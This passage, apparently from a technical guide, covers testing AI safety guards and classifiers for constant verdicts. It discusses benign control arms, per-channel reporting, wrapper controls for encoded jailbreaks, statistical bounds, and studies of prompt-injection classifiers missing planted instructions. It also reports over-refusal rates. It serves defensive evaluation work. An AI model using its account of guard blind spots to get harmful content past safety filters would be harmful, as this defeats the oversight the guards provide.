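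Researchers disagree on the best single summary. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the MCC to both balanced accuracy and discrimination, which they call bookmaker informedness. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends expected cost, which weights each kind of error by how much it matters. The choice isn't very important for finding constant verdicts, because all of these measures come from the same four counts, and a tester can publish those counts.

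### A report for each channel

A useful report gives the following for every channel that the product accepts:

- the number of harmful and benign inputs
- all four confusion counts
- failed calls, where the guard received the input but returned no usable verdict, for example because of a timeout or an answer that the parser couldn't read
- skipped inputs, which the guard could have taken but never received, for example because of a rate limit
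- unsupported inputs, which the guard doesn't accept
- recall and the false positive rate, with intervals.

If nobody tested a channel, its entries should read "not measured". Readers may assume the channel is fine if the report omits it or enters zeros.

Here is such a report for the worked example. It assumes that the product also accepts audio, which nobody tested.

| | Text | Images | Audio |
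|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Benign inputs | 8,100 | 900 | 0 |
| Harmful, flagged | 855 | 0 | Not measured |
| Harmful, labelled "safe" | 45 | 100 | Not measured |
| Benign, flagged | 405 | 0 | Not measured |
| Benign, labelled "safe" | 7,695 | 900 | Not measured |
| Failed calls | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Skipped inputs | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Unsupported inputs | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
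| Recall (95% interval) | 95% (93.4–96.2%) | 0% (0–3.7%) | Not measured |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 5% (4.5–5.5%) | 0% (0–0.4%) | Not measured |
| Discrimination | 90 points | 0 points | Not measured |
| Precision | 68% | Undefined: no flags | Not measured |
| Modal share | 0.86 | 1.0 | Not measured |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which still gives a sensible answer when a count is zero. The more familiar method, adding and subtracting two standard errors, would give the images an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 100 inputs are enough to establish the rate exactly. Wilson's upper limit is 3.7%, so the guard may still catch an occasional harmful image.

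The zeros for failed, skipped and unsupported images mean that the guard itself returned "safe" 1,000 times. If the guard accepted only text and the surrounding software dropped the images before calling it, the four confusion counts for images should be blank and the row for unsupported inputs should read 1,000. The same 100 harmful images would reach the target model in both cases, but the first would require investigating the classifier and the second would require adding an image guard.

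For the same reason, the report should state what the system does with an input that has no verdict, because blocking such inputs creates a usability problem and passing them creates a safety problem.

If a guard receives the text of a message but not the attached picture, it returns a real verdict on the text alone. Counting this as an ordinary "safe" verdict would be misleading, so the report should list which parts of a mixed input the guard received.

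### What developers and researchers report now

OpenAI's moderation service already returns some of this information. Its `category_applied_input_types` field lists the input types that each category's score covers. According to OpenAI's developer reference, *Moderations*, the list for violence can contain text, images or both, while the list for harassment can contain only text.

The list of input types matters because the flag and score can be misleading without it. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* prints the full result for an example image, a frame from a war film. Harassment has the flag "false", a score of about 0.001 and an empty list of input types. The flag seems to mean that the picture contains no harassment, and only the empty list shows that the score doesn't apply to the picture.

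A category's score doesn't reliably show whether the category supports an input type. Unsupported categories are supposed to score 0 for an image alone, but in the guide's example all seven have small positive scores. The harassment score is higher than the score for intent to self-harm, a category that does cover images. Developers should therefore check the list of input types instead of looking for zeros.

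The guide also explains that when a developer requests moderation alongside a generated answer, a failed moderation step can return an error instead of scores. Developers can therefore record verdicts, failures and unsupported categories separately, but they have to count these outcomes themselves because each response describes one request.

A developer may know that a score applies to images without knowing how accurate it is on them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that accepts text and images, but its only table of performance figures is headed "AUPRC (text only)". AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure that covers all thresholds at once. Since these figures cover only text, a reader should treat accuracy on images as "not measured".

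Among research benchmarks, a good example of separate outcome counts comes from Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*. They built 11,024 harmful requests for models that generate video with sound. Each request combines two or more of text, images, audio and video. They tested eight existing guards and one of their own, and published four outcomes for each. These are the counts for four of them:

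| Guard | Accepts | Detected | Missed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 3,916 | 2,783 | 0 | 4,325 |
| Shieldstral | Text and images | 4,416 | 5,308 | 0 | 1,300 |
| SafeWatch | Video and text | 1,072 | 4,428 | 0 | 5,524 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 7,882 | 3,142 | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues note that failures and skips "are not explicit safe verdicts". The skips match the combinations that each guard can't use. For example, Qwen3Guard's 4,325 skips are exactly the requests without text.

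The counts show how much the comparison depends on the denominator. Shieldstral detected more of the full benchmark than Qwen3Guard (40% against 36%), but Qwen3Guard detected more of the requests it attempted (58% against 45%). The first pair of figures matters more to someone choosing a guard for a product that accepts every combination. The second pair is a better measure of the classifiers themselves, but the comparison still isn't fair because the two guards attempted different requests.

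These counts are still not a full report for each channel. All 11,024 requests are harmful, so the table has no false positives or true negatives. "Missed" also includes requests that a guard read only in part, such as when a text guard received only the caption of a harmful video. The paper also handles failures differently across benchmarks. Recall on this benchmark counts every request in the denominator, while F1 on the others counts only valid predictions, so a guard that often failed could still have a good F1.

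### Small samples and many comparisons

Splitting results by channel makes the estimates less certain, because each channel has fewer inputs than the whole test. It also adds comparisons, so some channels will look bad by chance. If a tester checks 20 healthy channels and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Jiang and colleagues tested 550 benign inputs in ten combinations, with only 25 or 75 inputs in each. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model they used as a guard, flagged 1 of 25 inputs that combined text, an image and audio, and 8 of 25 that combined text, audio and video. The 95% intervals for these two false positive rates overlap, at roughly 1–20% and 17–52%.

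Even so, Qwen3-Omni's overall false positive rate of 10% probably understates the problem for text with audio and video. If the true rate were 10% for every combination, 8 or more flags in 25 inputs would occur about once in 400 tests. Multiplying that probability by ten, a cautious correction for having looked at ten combinations, gives 2.5%.

Constant verdicts are also much easier to detect than modest differences of this kind. A guard that caught half of all harmful images would miss 25 in a row only about once in 33 million tests, so even a small sample can rule out a guard that works moderately well. A false alarm creates little extra work, since the tester only has to send more inputs through that channel.

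Small samples make some summaries less usable. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) counts how many possible confusion tables leave a measure undefined. With 10 inputs, 11 of the 286 possible tables contain no flags, so their precision is undefined. With 100 inputs, this is true of 101 of 176,851 tables. These fractions aren't probabilities, because the tables aren't equally likely, but they are another reason to publish counts.

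Pulling estimates for small channels toward the overall average could partly conceal a constant verdict. Statisticians often use this method to improve noisy estimates for small groups, and it works well when the groups are broadly similar. A channel with a constant verdict is not similar to the others, and the method would pull its recall of 0% toward a pooled 85.5%.

A better approach is to require evidence that the guard works in each channel. Malik and colleagues did something like this after finding the constant answers. They counted a capability as demonstrated only if accuracy beat both chance and the most common answer by two standard errors, and balanced accuracy beat chance by two standard errors. For a guard tested on 25 harmful and 25 benign images, the second condition would require a balanced accuracy of about 0.64. The report would list a channel that fell short as "not shown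 to work", which is accurate whether the guard is broken or the test had too few inputs.

Testers can also limit the number of comparisons by splitting results only where the software or the classifier handles inputs differently. OpenAI's service has 13 categories and two input types, which makes 26 combinations. The documentation lists seven as unsupported, so testers can mark those without testing them and use all their test inputs on the other 19.

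## Why harmful test inputs need benign ones beside them

A test that sends a guard only harmful inputs measures only the flag rate on those inputs in each channel. A guard that gives every input the same verdict can produce a high rate, which looks like good detection, or a low rate, which looks like poor detection.

A perfect guard flags 100% of harmful inputs, and so does a guard that flags everything. A guard whose threshold is far too high flags 0%, and so does a guard that never receives the content. A tester who sees only the 100% or the 0% can't tell which guard produced it. These invented results add a benign arm:

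| Guard | Harmful inputs flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 points |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 points |
| Threshold too high | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 points |
| Never receives the content | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 points |

Adding benign inputs to the test distinguishes a perfect classifier from one that flags everything, since both flag every harmful input. It doesn't distinguish a classifier whose threshold is too high to flag anything in the test from one that receives no input, although the first might still flag a more blatant request.

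If a guard flags some but not all of the inputs in a harmful-only test, its verdict is not constant. But the test doesn't measure whether the guard flags harmful inputs more often than benign ones. A guard that flags 60% of harmful inputs might flag 5% of benign ones, or 60%.

### How to build the benign arm

The benign inputs should go through the same transformation and channel as the harmful ones. Suppose a guard flags 95 of 100 harmful messages in a cipher and 5 of 100 harmless messages in plain English. The 90-point difference could come from the harmful content or from the cipher. If the guard also flags 95 of 100 harmless messages in the cipher, it isn't distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones there.

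*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Fairoze and colleagues tested commercial guards with encodings the guards couldn't decode, but calibrated against plain text. A false positive rate from plain text doesn't show how often a guard would flag harmless encoded messages.

The harmful and benign inputs should also match in topic. If the harmful inputs are about weapons and the benign ones are about cooking, a guard that reacts to any mention of weapons will seem to detect harm. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard collection of jailbreak test requests, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic, such as a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses even closer pairs that differ by only a few words, such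 as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process.

Some benchmarks have no benign counterparts to their harmful requests, so testers have to write their own. *Membrane* (2026) used a language model to write a benign request similar in topic and style to each harmful one, and then had people check the results.

The benign inputs should also match the harmful ones in length. According to Zhang and colleagues, the harmful requests in JailbreakBench are about 86 characters long and the benign ones about 74, and length alone predicts the label better than chance (an AUROC of 0.65). To account for this, in *Unread or Unenforced?* they calculated the greatest discrimination that a rule based only on length could achieve while flagging as many inputs as the guard. Their six guard results exceeded this limit by 10 to 32 percentage points.

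A classifier that gives every input the same verdict has zero discrimination between harmful and benign inputs, even if the two sets are poorly matched. Matching matters when discrimination is above zero, because the classifier might be responding to differences in topic or length rather than to harm.

Testers have to decide how difficult the benign inputs should be. Ordinary ones, such as maths questions, show how often a guard would disrupt everyday use. Difficult ones resemble attacks in their wording, topic or form, and show whether the guard relies on those features.

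Ordinary and difficult benign inputs can give very different results. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open text guard, on plain text. It flagged all 100 harmful requests, 13 of 100 ordinary benign requests and 78 of 100 difficult benign ones. Its discrimination was therefore 87 points with the ordinary set and 22 points with the difficult set, and an average of the two would not accurately describe its performance on either.

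*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar split for defences that change how a target model responds. The model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions with either of two such defences, but the defences raised refusals of XSTest's safe but alarming-looking prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Harmless inputs can be difficult in different ways. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) uses separate sets for harmless uses of words like "kill", harmless requests framed like attacks, and harmless requests close in structure to harmful ones, alongside a set of ordinary safe requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) includes harmless role-play prompts because many jailbreaks use role play. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks 17.5% of the time.

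Finally, the tester should also send both the harmful and the benign inputs in plain text. Suppose a guard flags 99% of harmless messages in a cipher. If it flags 10% of the same messages in plain text, the cipher or its accompanying instructions probably caused most of the flags. If it flags 95% of them in plain text, the guard over-flags in general. The two guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* differed by 22 percentage points in how often they flagged unencoded benign requests.

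Zhang and colleagues had to withdraw a conclusion because they lacked this baseline. They had seen a model refuse fewer harmless encoded requests after each stage of its training, and concluded that training was gradually repairing its handling of encoded text. When they added plain-text requests, they found that refusals of harmless ones had also fallen, from 45% to 16%.

### The harm gap and the wrapper control

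Discrimination measures a guard. The *harm gap* applies the same subtraction to a target model's refusals:

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

Zhang and colleagues use the harm gap to test whether refusals depend on the request or on its appearance. They subtract the harm gap for encoded requests from the one for plain-text requests and call the result the "gap lost". In their most extreme case, a model's harm gap fell from 82 points in plain text to 0 when the requests were encoded.

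A guard's flags are easy to count, but deciding whether a response is a refusal takes judgment. The researchers used another language model to classify the responses, and it counted those that merely repeated the encoded message as refusals. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without those responses and set aside any result that changed by more than its margin of error.

They also checked whether the target models could decode harmful and harmless messages equally well, since a model might refuse harmless messages simply because it couldn't read them. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the shares of harmful and harmless messages the model could decode differed by at most two percentage points.

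A further problem is that an encoded request usually comes with instructions, which tell the model that the text is encoded and ask it to respond. Comparing an encoded request with a plain one therefore changes two things at once. In a *wrapper control*, the tester puts untransformed content inside the same instructions. With harmful and benign requests in each condition, this makes six groups of inputs. Suppose a target model gives these invented results:

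| Condition | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Plain text inside the instructions | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Encoded text inside the instructions | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The total loss is 60 points. It splits into two parts:

gap lost = (plain gap − wrapper gap) + (wrapper gap − encoded gap) = 50 + 10.

Most of the loss therefore came from the instructions. Without the wrapper control, a tester would have attributed all of it to the encoding. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the instructions accounted for most of the loss on two of four models and almost none of it on a third model.

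The wrapper control can also set a minimum standard for guards. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues report a guard's result on an encoding only if the guard flags more of the encoded harmful messages than of the harmless plain messages inside the same instructions. One result failed this check. They base the minimum on the harmless messages because a working guard should flag harmful plain text whatever surrounds it.

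All of this adds little computing time. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, every condition for one model took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Earlier harmless controls

Harmless controls date back to the first systematic studies of jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) also tested each attack with one harmless question and recorded whether the model answered it correctly. Under two role-play attacks, Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused all 32 harmful requests, but it also refused the harmless question both times. Without that question, the model would have appeared to have excellent safety.

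One question isn't enough to establish a rate, though, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the harmless question under eight attacks, all involving encodings. Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that the model couldn't understand complex inputs. They also sent encoded requests without any instructions, which complements the wrapper control.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, measures how often models refuse safe prompts, using 250 that resemble unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them when run with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).

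XSTest includes 200 unsafe prompts because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on its safe prompts. A model from Mistral fully refused fewer than 1% of the safe prompts, the best result in the study, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. Every prompt was a single plain English sentence, so XSTest doesn't show how models treat harmless text in a cipher.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) came closer to doing so. It put benign requests into the form of jailbreaks and sent them to a safety-trained model. The experiment tested whether jailbreaks make answers worse, so it scored answer quality instead of counting refusals. The jailbreaks did make answers worse, though *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that stronger models lose less.

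### An audit of thirteen papers

To find out how often researchers test benign inputs as well as harmful ones, Zhang and colleagues read the full text of eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, such as ciphers, translation and ASCII art, and of two benchmarks of excessive refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench. For each, they recorded whether the researchers applied their transformation to benign content, and whether they then reported a refusal rate or false positive rate.

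| What the paper did with benign content | Attack papers | Refusal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Had no benign arm | 9 | 0 |
| Sent it only in plain form | 0 | 2 |
| Transformed it, but scored ability instead of refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Transformed it and reported false positives | 1 | 0 |

Members of the same team wrote one of the nine papers without a benign arm. *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, was the paper that scored ability.

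The main text of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* says that neither kind of study runs this test, but its supplement records one exception. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewrote 50 harmful requests as harmless ones, encoded them in five ways and reported false-flag rates of up to 16%. The audit cites 40% for another model, from a later version of their paper.

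The audit is decent evidence that benign arms were uncommon in this kind of research. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because the thirteen papers came from one curated collection of 419 and the method could miss a rate that appears only in a chart. The researchers also misclassified the exception on their first reading. Even that paper lacked a full set of controls, because it reported false positives on one arm without the paired plain-text results needed to calculate how much of the harm gap an encoding removes.

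The gap seems narrower for jailbreaks that don't use encodings. *GuardrailAgent*, *Making Your LLMs More Objective* and *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* all use harmless requests that look like attacks, and none comes from the team behind the audit.

### Objections to adding a benign arm

Zhang and colleagues argue that a score can't measure safety behaviour under an encoding if a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones gets the same score as a model that doesn't. They take no position on refusing all encoded text, which may be a sensible policy because few legitimate users send it.

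An operator who wants to block every encoded message can use a simple format check instead of a classifier. The danger is mistaking a classifier's blanket blocking for detection of harmful content. If the operator later decides to accept encoded messages, perhaps because programmers paste encoded data into a coding assistant, the classifier will still block them all. Attackers can also exploit blanket blocking. Zhang and colleagues note in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that someone who can't get a harmful answer from a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests.

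Benign encoded messages may be rare, which would limit the damage from false positives. Their rarity doesn't affect the flag rate on either harmful or benign messages.

Harmless encoded messages can be rare overall but common within their channel. If one message in 1,000 is encoded and 90% of those are harmless, blocking every encoded message would wrongly stop only 0.09% of traffic, but nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes. An operator can estimate these shares by sampling its own logs. The objection that harmless inputs are rare mostly doesn't apply to images and audio, because people send harmless pictures and recordings all the time.

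If a guard misses all of 100 plainly harmful inputs, it needs repair whatever it does with benign ones, so benign inputs are not needed to decide whether to rely on it. They are still useful for finding the fault. If the software had swapped the two labels, for example, a good guard would appear to flag no harmful inputs and nearly all benign ones.

If a guard flags none of the benign test inputs, that is weak evidence that it always answers "safe", because working guards also pass most benign inputs. A guard that flags 1% of ordinary benign inputs would flag none in a sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

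Difficult benign inputs are more informative than easy ones because working guards often flag some of them by mistake. If a guard flags 10% of those sent as plain text and works the same way in another channel, it would flag none of 100 there only about once in 38,000 tests. WildGuard flagged 78 of 100 difficult requests sent as text, but none when Zhang and colleagues sent such requests as images.

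### What the benign arm leaves open

Even when a test includes both harmful and benign inputs, the counts don't show why a verdict is constant. The researchers knew the cause for WildGuard because it accepts only text and their software dropped each image before calling it. The cause can be harder to find with encoded text, because a guard that fails to recover the content and one that recovers it but fails to act on it produce the same zero counts.

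Results near 100% on both arms are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encoding had stopped the models from distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, or had pushed refusals of both so close to the maximum that a yes/no measure no longer showed the difference. They suggest that a graded measure of refusal could settle this. A guard's underlying score can serve the same purpose.

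## Tests that expose a constant verdict

Two inputs are enough to disprove a constant verdict. If a guard flags one image and passes another, its verdict on images varies. Proving that a verdict is constant is harder, because after any number of identical labels the next input could still get the other one. A tester therefore gives the guard every reasonable chance to change its label, by taking these steps in each channel:

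1. Count the distinct inputs that reach the classifier.
2. Send positive controls.
3. Send harmful and benign inputs in the same form.
4. Count the distinct verdicts and calculate the modal share.
5. Inspect the raw scores.
6. Replace the content with a blank.
7. Repeat the test after every update.

### Counting inputs at the classifier's entrance

A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input can't return more distinct verdicts than it receives distinct inputs. If a tester sends 100 different pictures but the classifier receives the same data each time, its verdict must be constant. The tester can check for this by logging a hash (a short code computed from the data) of whatever the classifier receives and counting the distinct hashes.

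Zhang and colleagues made a similar count before the image test in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their 100 requests contained 100 images but only one distinct text, a fixed sentence telling the model to answer the question in the image. The text-only guards therefore received the same sentence 100 times.

The tester should count distinct inputs after the last step that converts or shortens them. Text recognition software can turn 100 different photographs into 100 empty strings, and a length limit can remove the only part where two documents differ. Even if 100 distinct inputs reach the classifier, it might ignore their content.

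Missing logs can make a strange result impossible to explain. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for attacks in the material an agent reads. They ran it both directly and through a scanner that first changes the text's spacing. One input was invented text that looked like a private login key. The scanner blocked it with an attack score of 0.997, but the classifier on its own labelled it harmless with a confidence of 0.994.

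If the same model had scored the same text both times, a different threshold couldn't explain this disagreement. But Singh and Srinivasa hadn't kept the text the scanner produced or recorded the model versions, so they couldn't tell whether a difference in the text or in the model was responsible.

### Positive controls

Singh and Srinivasa used three positive controls, all with openly jailbreak-style wording. They also sent 19 attack scenarios, each combining the files of a small software project in which an attacker had planted instructions, and five examples of data that an agent might transmit. Four of these examples contained invented sensitive data, and the fifth was a harmless summary.

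| Classifier | Attack scenarios flagged | Data examples flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, run directly | 0 of 19 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| PromptGuard 2, through the scanner | 0 of 19 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier | 0 of 19 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Without the controls, PromptGuard 2 would have passed all 24 inputs when run directly, just as a disconnected classifier would. Its three flags, all on controls, show that its verdict on text is not constant.

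The tests don't explain the classifier's 19 misses. The researchers cut each scenario to its first 512 tokens and couldn't confirm that the planted instructions fell within them, so the classifier may never have processed some of the attacks. They also couldn't conclude that the scenarios' documentation-like style caused the "safe" labels, or that a classifier that flags jailbreak wording would stop an agent from sending out secrets.

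The controls also did not test a running system. In a separate experiment, Singh and Srinivasa put the scanner inside an agent that handled simulated banking tasks. The scanner allowed all 26 messages it scanned, including eight that contained the attack. They sent no control through the agent, so nobody observed the running system blocking anything. A control should pass through every gateway, converter and parser that real content passes through.

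The tester should send the control, an input the guard ought to flag, through the channel under test. If the guard passes a control sent as an image, the tester should send the same words as text. If the guard flags the text, the fault is specific to images. If it passes the text too, the control may be a poor one. Some guards check images for only some kinds of harm, so the tester needs at least one control for each category that matters.

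A few good controls are enough to detect a complete failure. If a working guard has an independent 80% chance of flagging each of five controls, it will miss all five only about once in 3,000 tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why some tests need so few inputs. How strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another depends on how much more probable the result is under the first. In one of Kaur's examples, a method for eliciting harmful output works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a benchmark where harm is rare.

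A guard that always returns "safe" will never flag any of 100 ordinary benign inputs, while a working guard that flags 1% of such inputs has about a 37% chance of flagging none of them. Seeing no flags is therefore only about 2.7 times as probable under a constant "safe" verdict. If a working guard flags a particular control 80% of the time, it misses that control 20% of the time, so a single miss is five times as probable under a constant "safe" verdict. In this case, one missed control is stronger evidence of a constant verdict than 100 benign inputs that all pass.

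### Two arms and the modal share

Positive controls can't expose a guard that flags everything, so the tester also needs benign inputs that match the harmful ones. It helps to use equal numbers of each. With 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs, the modal share (the fraction of inputs that get the most common verdict) is 0.5 for a perfect guard and 1.0 for a constant one. A guard that guesses at random also has a modal share close to 0.5, so a low value rules out a constant verdict but doesn't show that the guard works.

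*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) illustrates what the modal share can show beyond accuracy. The model had to sort pictures of bowel tissue into nine types. The test set had 200 pictures of each type, so a perfect classifier would have a modal share of 0.11.

One prompt asked for a probability for each type and forbade any commentary, reasoning or chosen answer. The model was right on about 18% of the pictures. Its modal share was 0.81 and it chose only seven of the nine types, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Removing the prohibition and allowing a longer answer lowered the modal share to 0.21 and raised accuracy to 38%. Allowing a longer answer while keeping the prohibition made no difference.

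In a pilot with 100 pictures, a similar prompt without descriptions of the tissue types gave a modal share of 0.99 and an accuracy of 11%, the same as a constant answer would score. Developers often give guards similar instructions, such as "return only a label", because short answers are easier for software to read. A tester should therefore use the deployed guard's exact prompt and output format.

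Malik and colleagues found a nearly constant answer by counting labels in the same way. Their compressed model scored 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which first looked like a catastrophic loss of ability. The model had answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, a modal share of 0.986. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer instead of asking it for a letter.

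Balanced accuracy revealed that the same model also gave every input the same label on each of three other tasks: CoLA (judging grammar), MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and BoolQ (answering yes/no questions about a passage). Its accuracy on each task equalled the share of the most common answer, which was 65.7%, 69.7% and 62.7% respectively.

A constant label can also produce a low accuracy. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, the model scored 36.5%, and the most common answer made up 63.5% of the test. The rarer answer made up the other 36.5%, so a model that always gave it would get the same score. Readers can make this comparison with published results, and an accuracy equal to either label's share of the test is a good reason to ask for the confusion counts.

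Malik and colleagues require balanced accuracy to beat chance by two standard errors. With 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs, a guard must score above about 0.57, equivalent to a discrimination of 14 percentage points. With 300 of each, the threshold is about 0.54, or 8 points. A guard that passes has varied its verdicts in the right direction. Failure doesn't prove that the verdict is constant, because a weak guard can also fail.

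### What zero flags can establish

Suppose that a guard flags a share p of the inputs in an arm. The probability that it flags none of n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For guards, it gives:

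| Inputs sent, none flagged | Upper bound on the flag rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Wilson's two-sided interval gives slightly higher limits. For samples larger than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation to the one-sided bound.

A tester can also use the formula to choose a sample size. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a flag, the tester needs 29 inputs if the guard's flag rate is 10%, 59 if it is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. Carter and Woolson point out that the confidence level is a choice and that early studies can use a lower one. At 90% confidence, a tester needs 22 inputs instead of 29 for a guard with a 10% flag rate.

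The same bound applies to a guard that flags everything. If it flags all of 100 benign inputs, the upper bound on the share it would pass is 3%.

A tester should decide in advance how low the bound has to be. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems raised no false alarms on 20 control components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, rather than a rate of zero, and compares it with a tolerance of 20% set beforehand. It adds that the limit doesn't cover kinds of component missing from the sample. Similarly, a bound from screenshots doesn't apply to photographs.

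The inputs also have to be independent. The eight attack messages in the banking experiment would give an upper bound of 31% if they were independent, but they came from only four runs of the agent. Repeated runs matched exactly, so the true uncertainty is larger. For the same reason, testing ten requests in ten fonts each gives less information than testing 100 different requests.

A count of zero is only as reliable as the counting method. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before interpreting a report of none. A tester of guards should likewise check that the logging software would record a flag if one occurred, and a positive control is one way to do this.

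### Comparing two arms or two channels

Fisher's exact test suits a comparison between harmful and benign inputs in one channel, because the two groups contain different inputs. It holds the total number of flags fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would split them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed.

*PresenceBench* (2026) reports another kind of safety test, in which language models failed a basic safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under one set-up and 1 of 72 under another. The difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's test, p = 0.116), and the paper does not claim that the first set-up is less safe.

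With 100 inputs in each arm and no benign inputs flagged, a guard would need to flag six harmful inputs for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Flagging five would give 0.059. A low p-value is evidence that the guard flags the two arms at different rates, but a high one isn't evidence of a constant verdict, because the p-value is 1 both when the guard flags nothing and when it flags exactly half of each arm.

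When a tester sends the same requests through two channels, the results are paired, so McNemar's test is the right one. It uses only the requests whose labels differ between the channels. If the channel made no difference, each of these requests would be equally likely to have changed in either direction.

Suppose a guard flags 60 of 100 harmful requests as text and 52 of them as images. It flags nine only as text and one only as an image. McNemar's test gives the probability that ten fair coin tosses would split 9–1 or more unevenly, which is about 2%. Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.3 because it would wrongly treat the requests as two unrelated samples. Zhang and colleagues use the exact version of McNemar's test for their paired comparisons.

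McNemar's test alone can't identify a constant verdict. A guard that gives the same constant verdict in both channels produces no changed labels. If a guard flags 80% of harmful requests as text but flags every image whatever its content, the test on harmful requests will make the guard look better on images. The tester should therefore run it on the benign requests as well.

### Knowledge of the interface

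A tester can never reduce the upper bound to zero from outputs alone, but can sometimes do so by knowing how the software is connected. For example, if the surrounding code removes every image before calling the guard, no image can affect the verdict, including untested ones.

Zhang and colleagues knew this about the two text-only guards that passed all 300 of their image inputs, so they describe the constant verdict as a fact about the interface. They don't extend the claim to a commercial service whose workings a customer can't inspect, or to a system that extracts text from images before calling a text guard. For those systems, 300 passes would only support an upper bound of 1% on the share of similar images flagged.

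A tester's understanding of the interface can be outdated or wrong, so it's still worth sending a few controls. If a guard that supposedly receives no images flags one picture but passes another sent with the same text, the tester has misunderstood the system.

### Raw scores

When every verdict is the same, the scores behind the verdicts can help to locate the fault.

- If all the scores are identical, the content probably has no effect on the calculation. The software may have dropped it, or the category may not cover the channel.
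- If the scores vary but are no higher for harmful inputs, something about the inputs affects the classifier, but it isn't distinguishing harm.
- If harmful inputs score higher but every score is on the same side of the threshold, a different threshold could help.

Scores can vary for trivial reasons, such as randomness in the classifier or differences in image size. Sending the same input several times shows how much randomness alone changes the score. The tester should also confirm that the software reads the scores at the position where the classifier outputs its verdict.

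Singh and Srinivasa recorded PromptGuard 2's confidence in its chosen label, which was at least 0.991 for all 19 attack scenarios. The attack scores were therefore at most about 0.009, far below any ordinary threshold. They could still have been higher than the scores of harmless project files, but the test included no such files.

Detailed outputs can also show whether a setting had any effect. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites each prompt in several ways and chooses a response by majority vote. One setting gave the defence the original request behind an encoded attack. It changed attack success by only one to three points, which could have meant that it was disconnected. But they compared the stored responses and found that the setting had changed 96 of 100 for one target model and all 100 for another, so it was working but had little effect on attack success.

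### Replacing the content with a blank

A blank input tests what a guard does when there's nothing to judge. In Omni-UBench, Wang and colleagues took inputs from seven collections and removed their content while keeping their size:

- They replaced text with a repeated placeholder word, to about the same number of tokens.
- They replaced images with a plain background of the same dimensions.
- They replaced audio with silence of the same duration.
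- They replaced video with a blank clip of the same duration, frame rate and resolution.

None of these placeholders contains anything harmful, so every "unsafe" verdict counts as a false positive. The false positive rates for six of the models were:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
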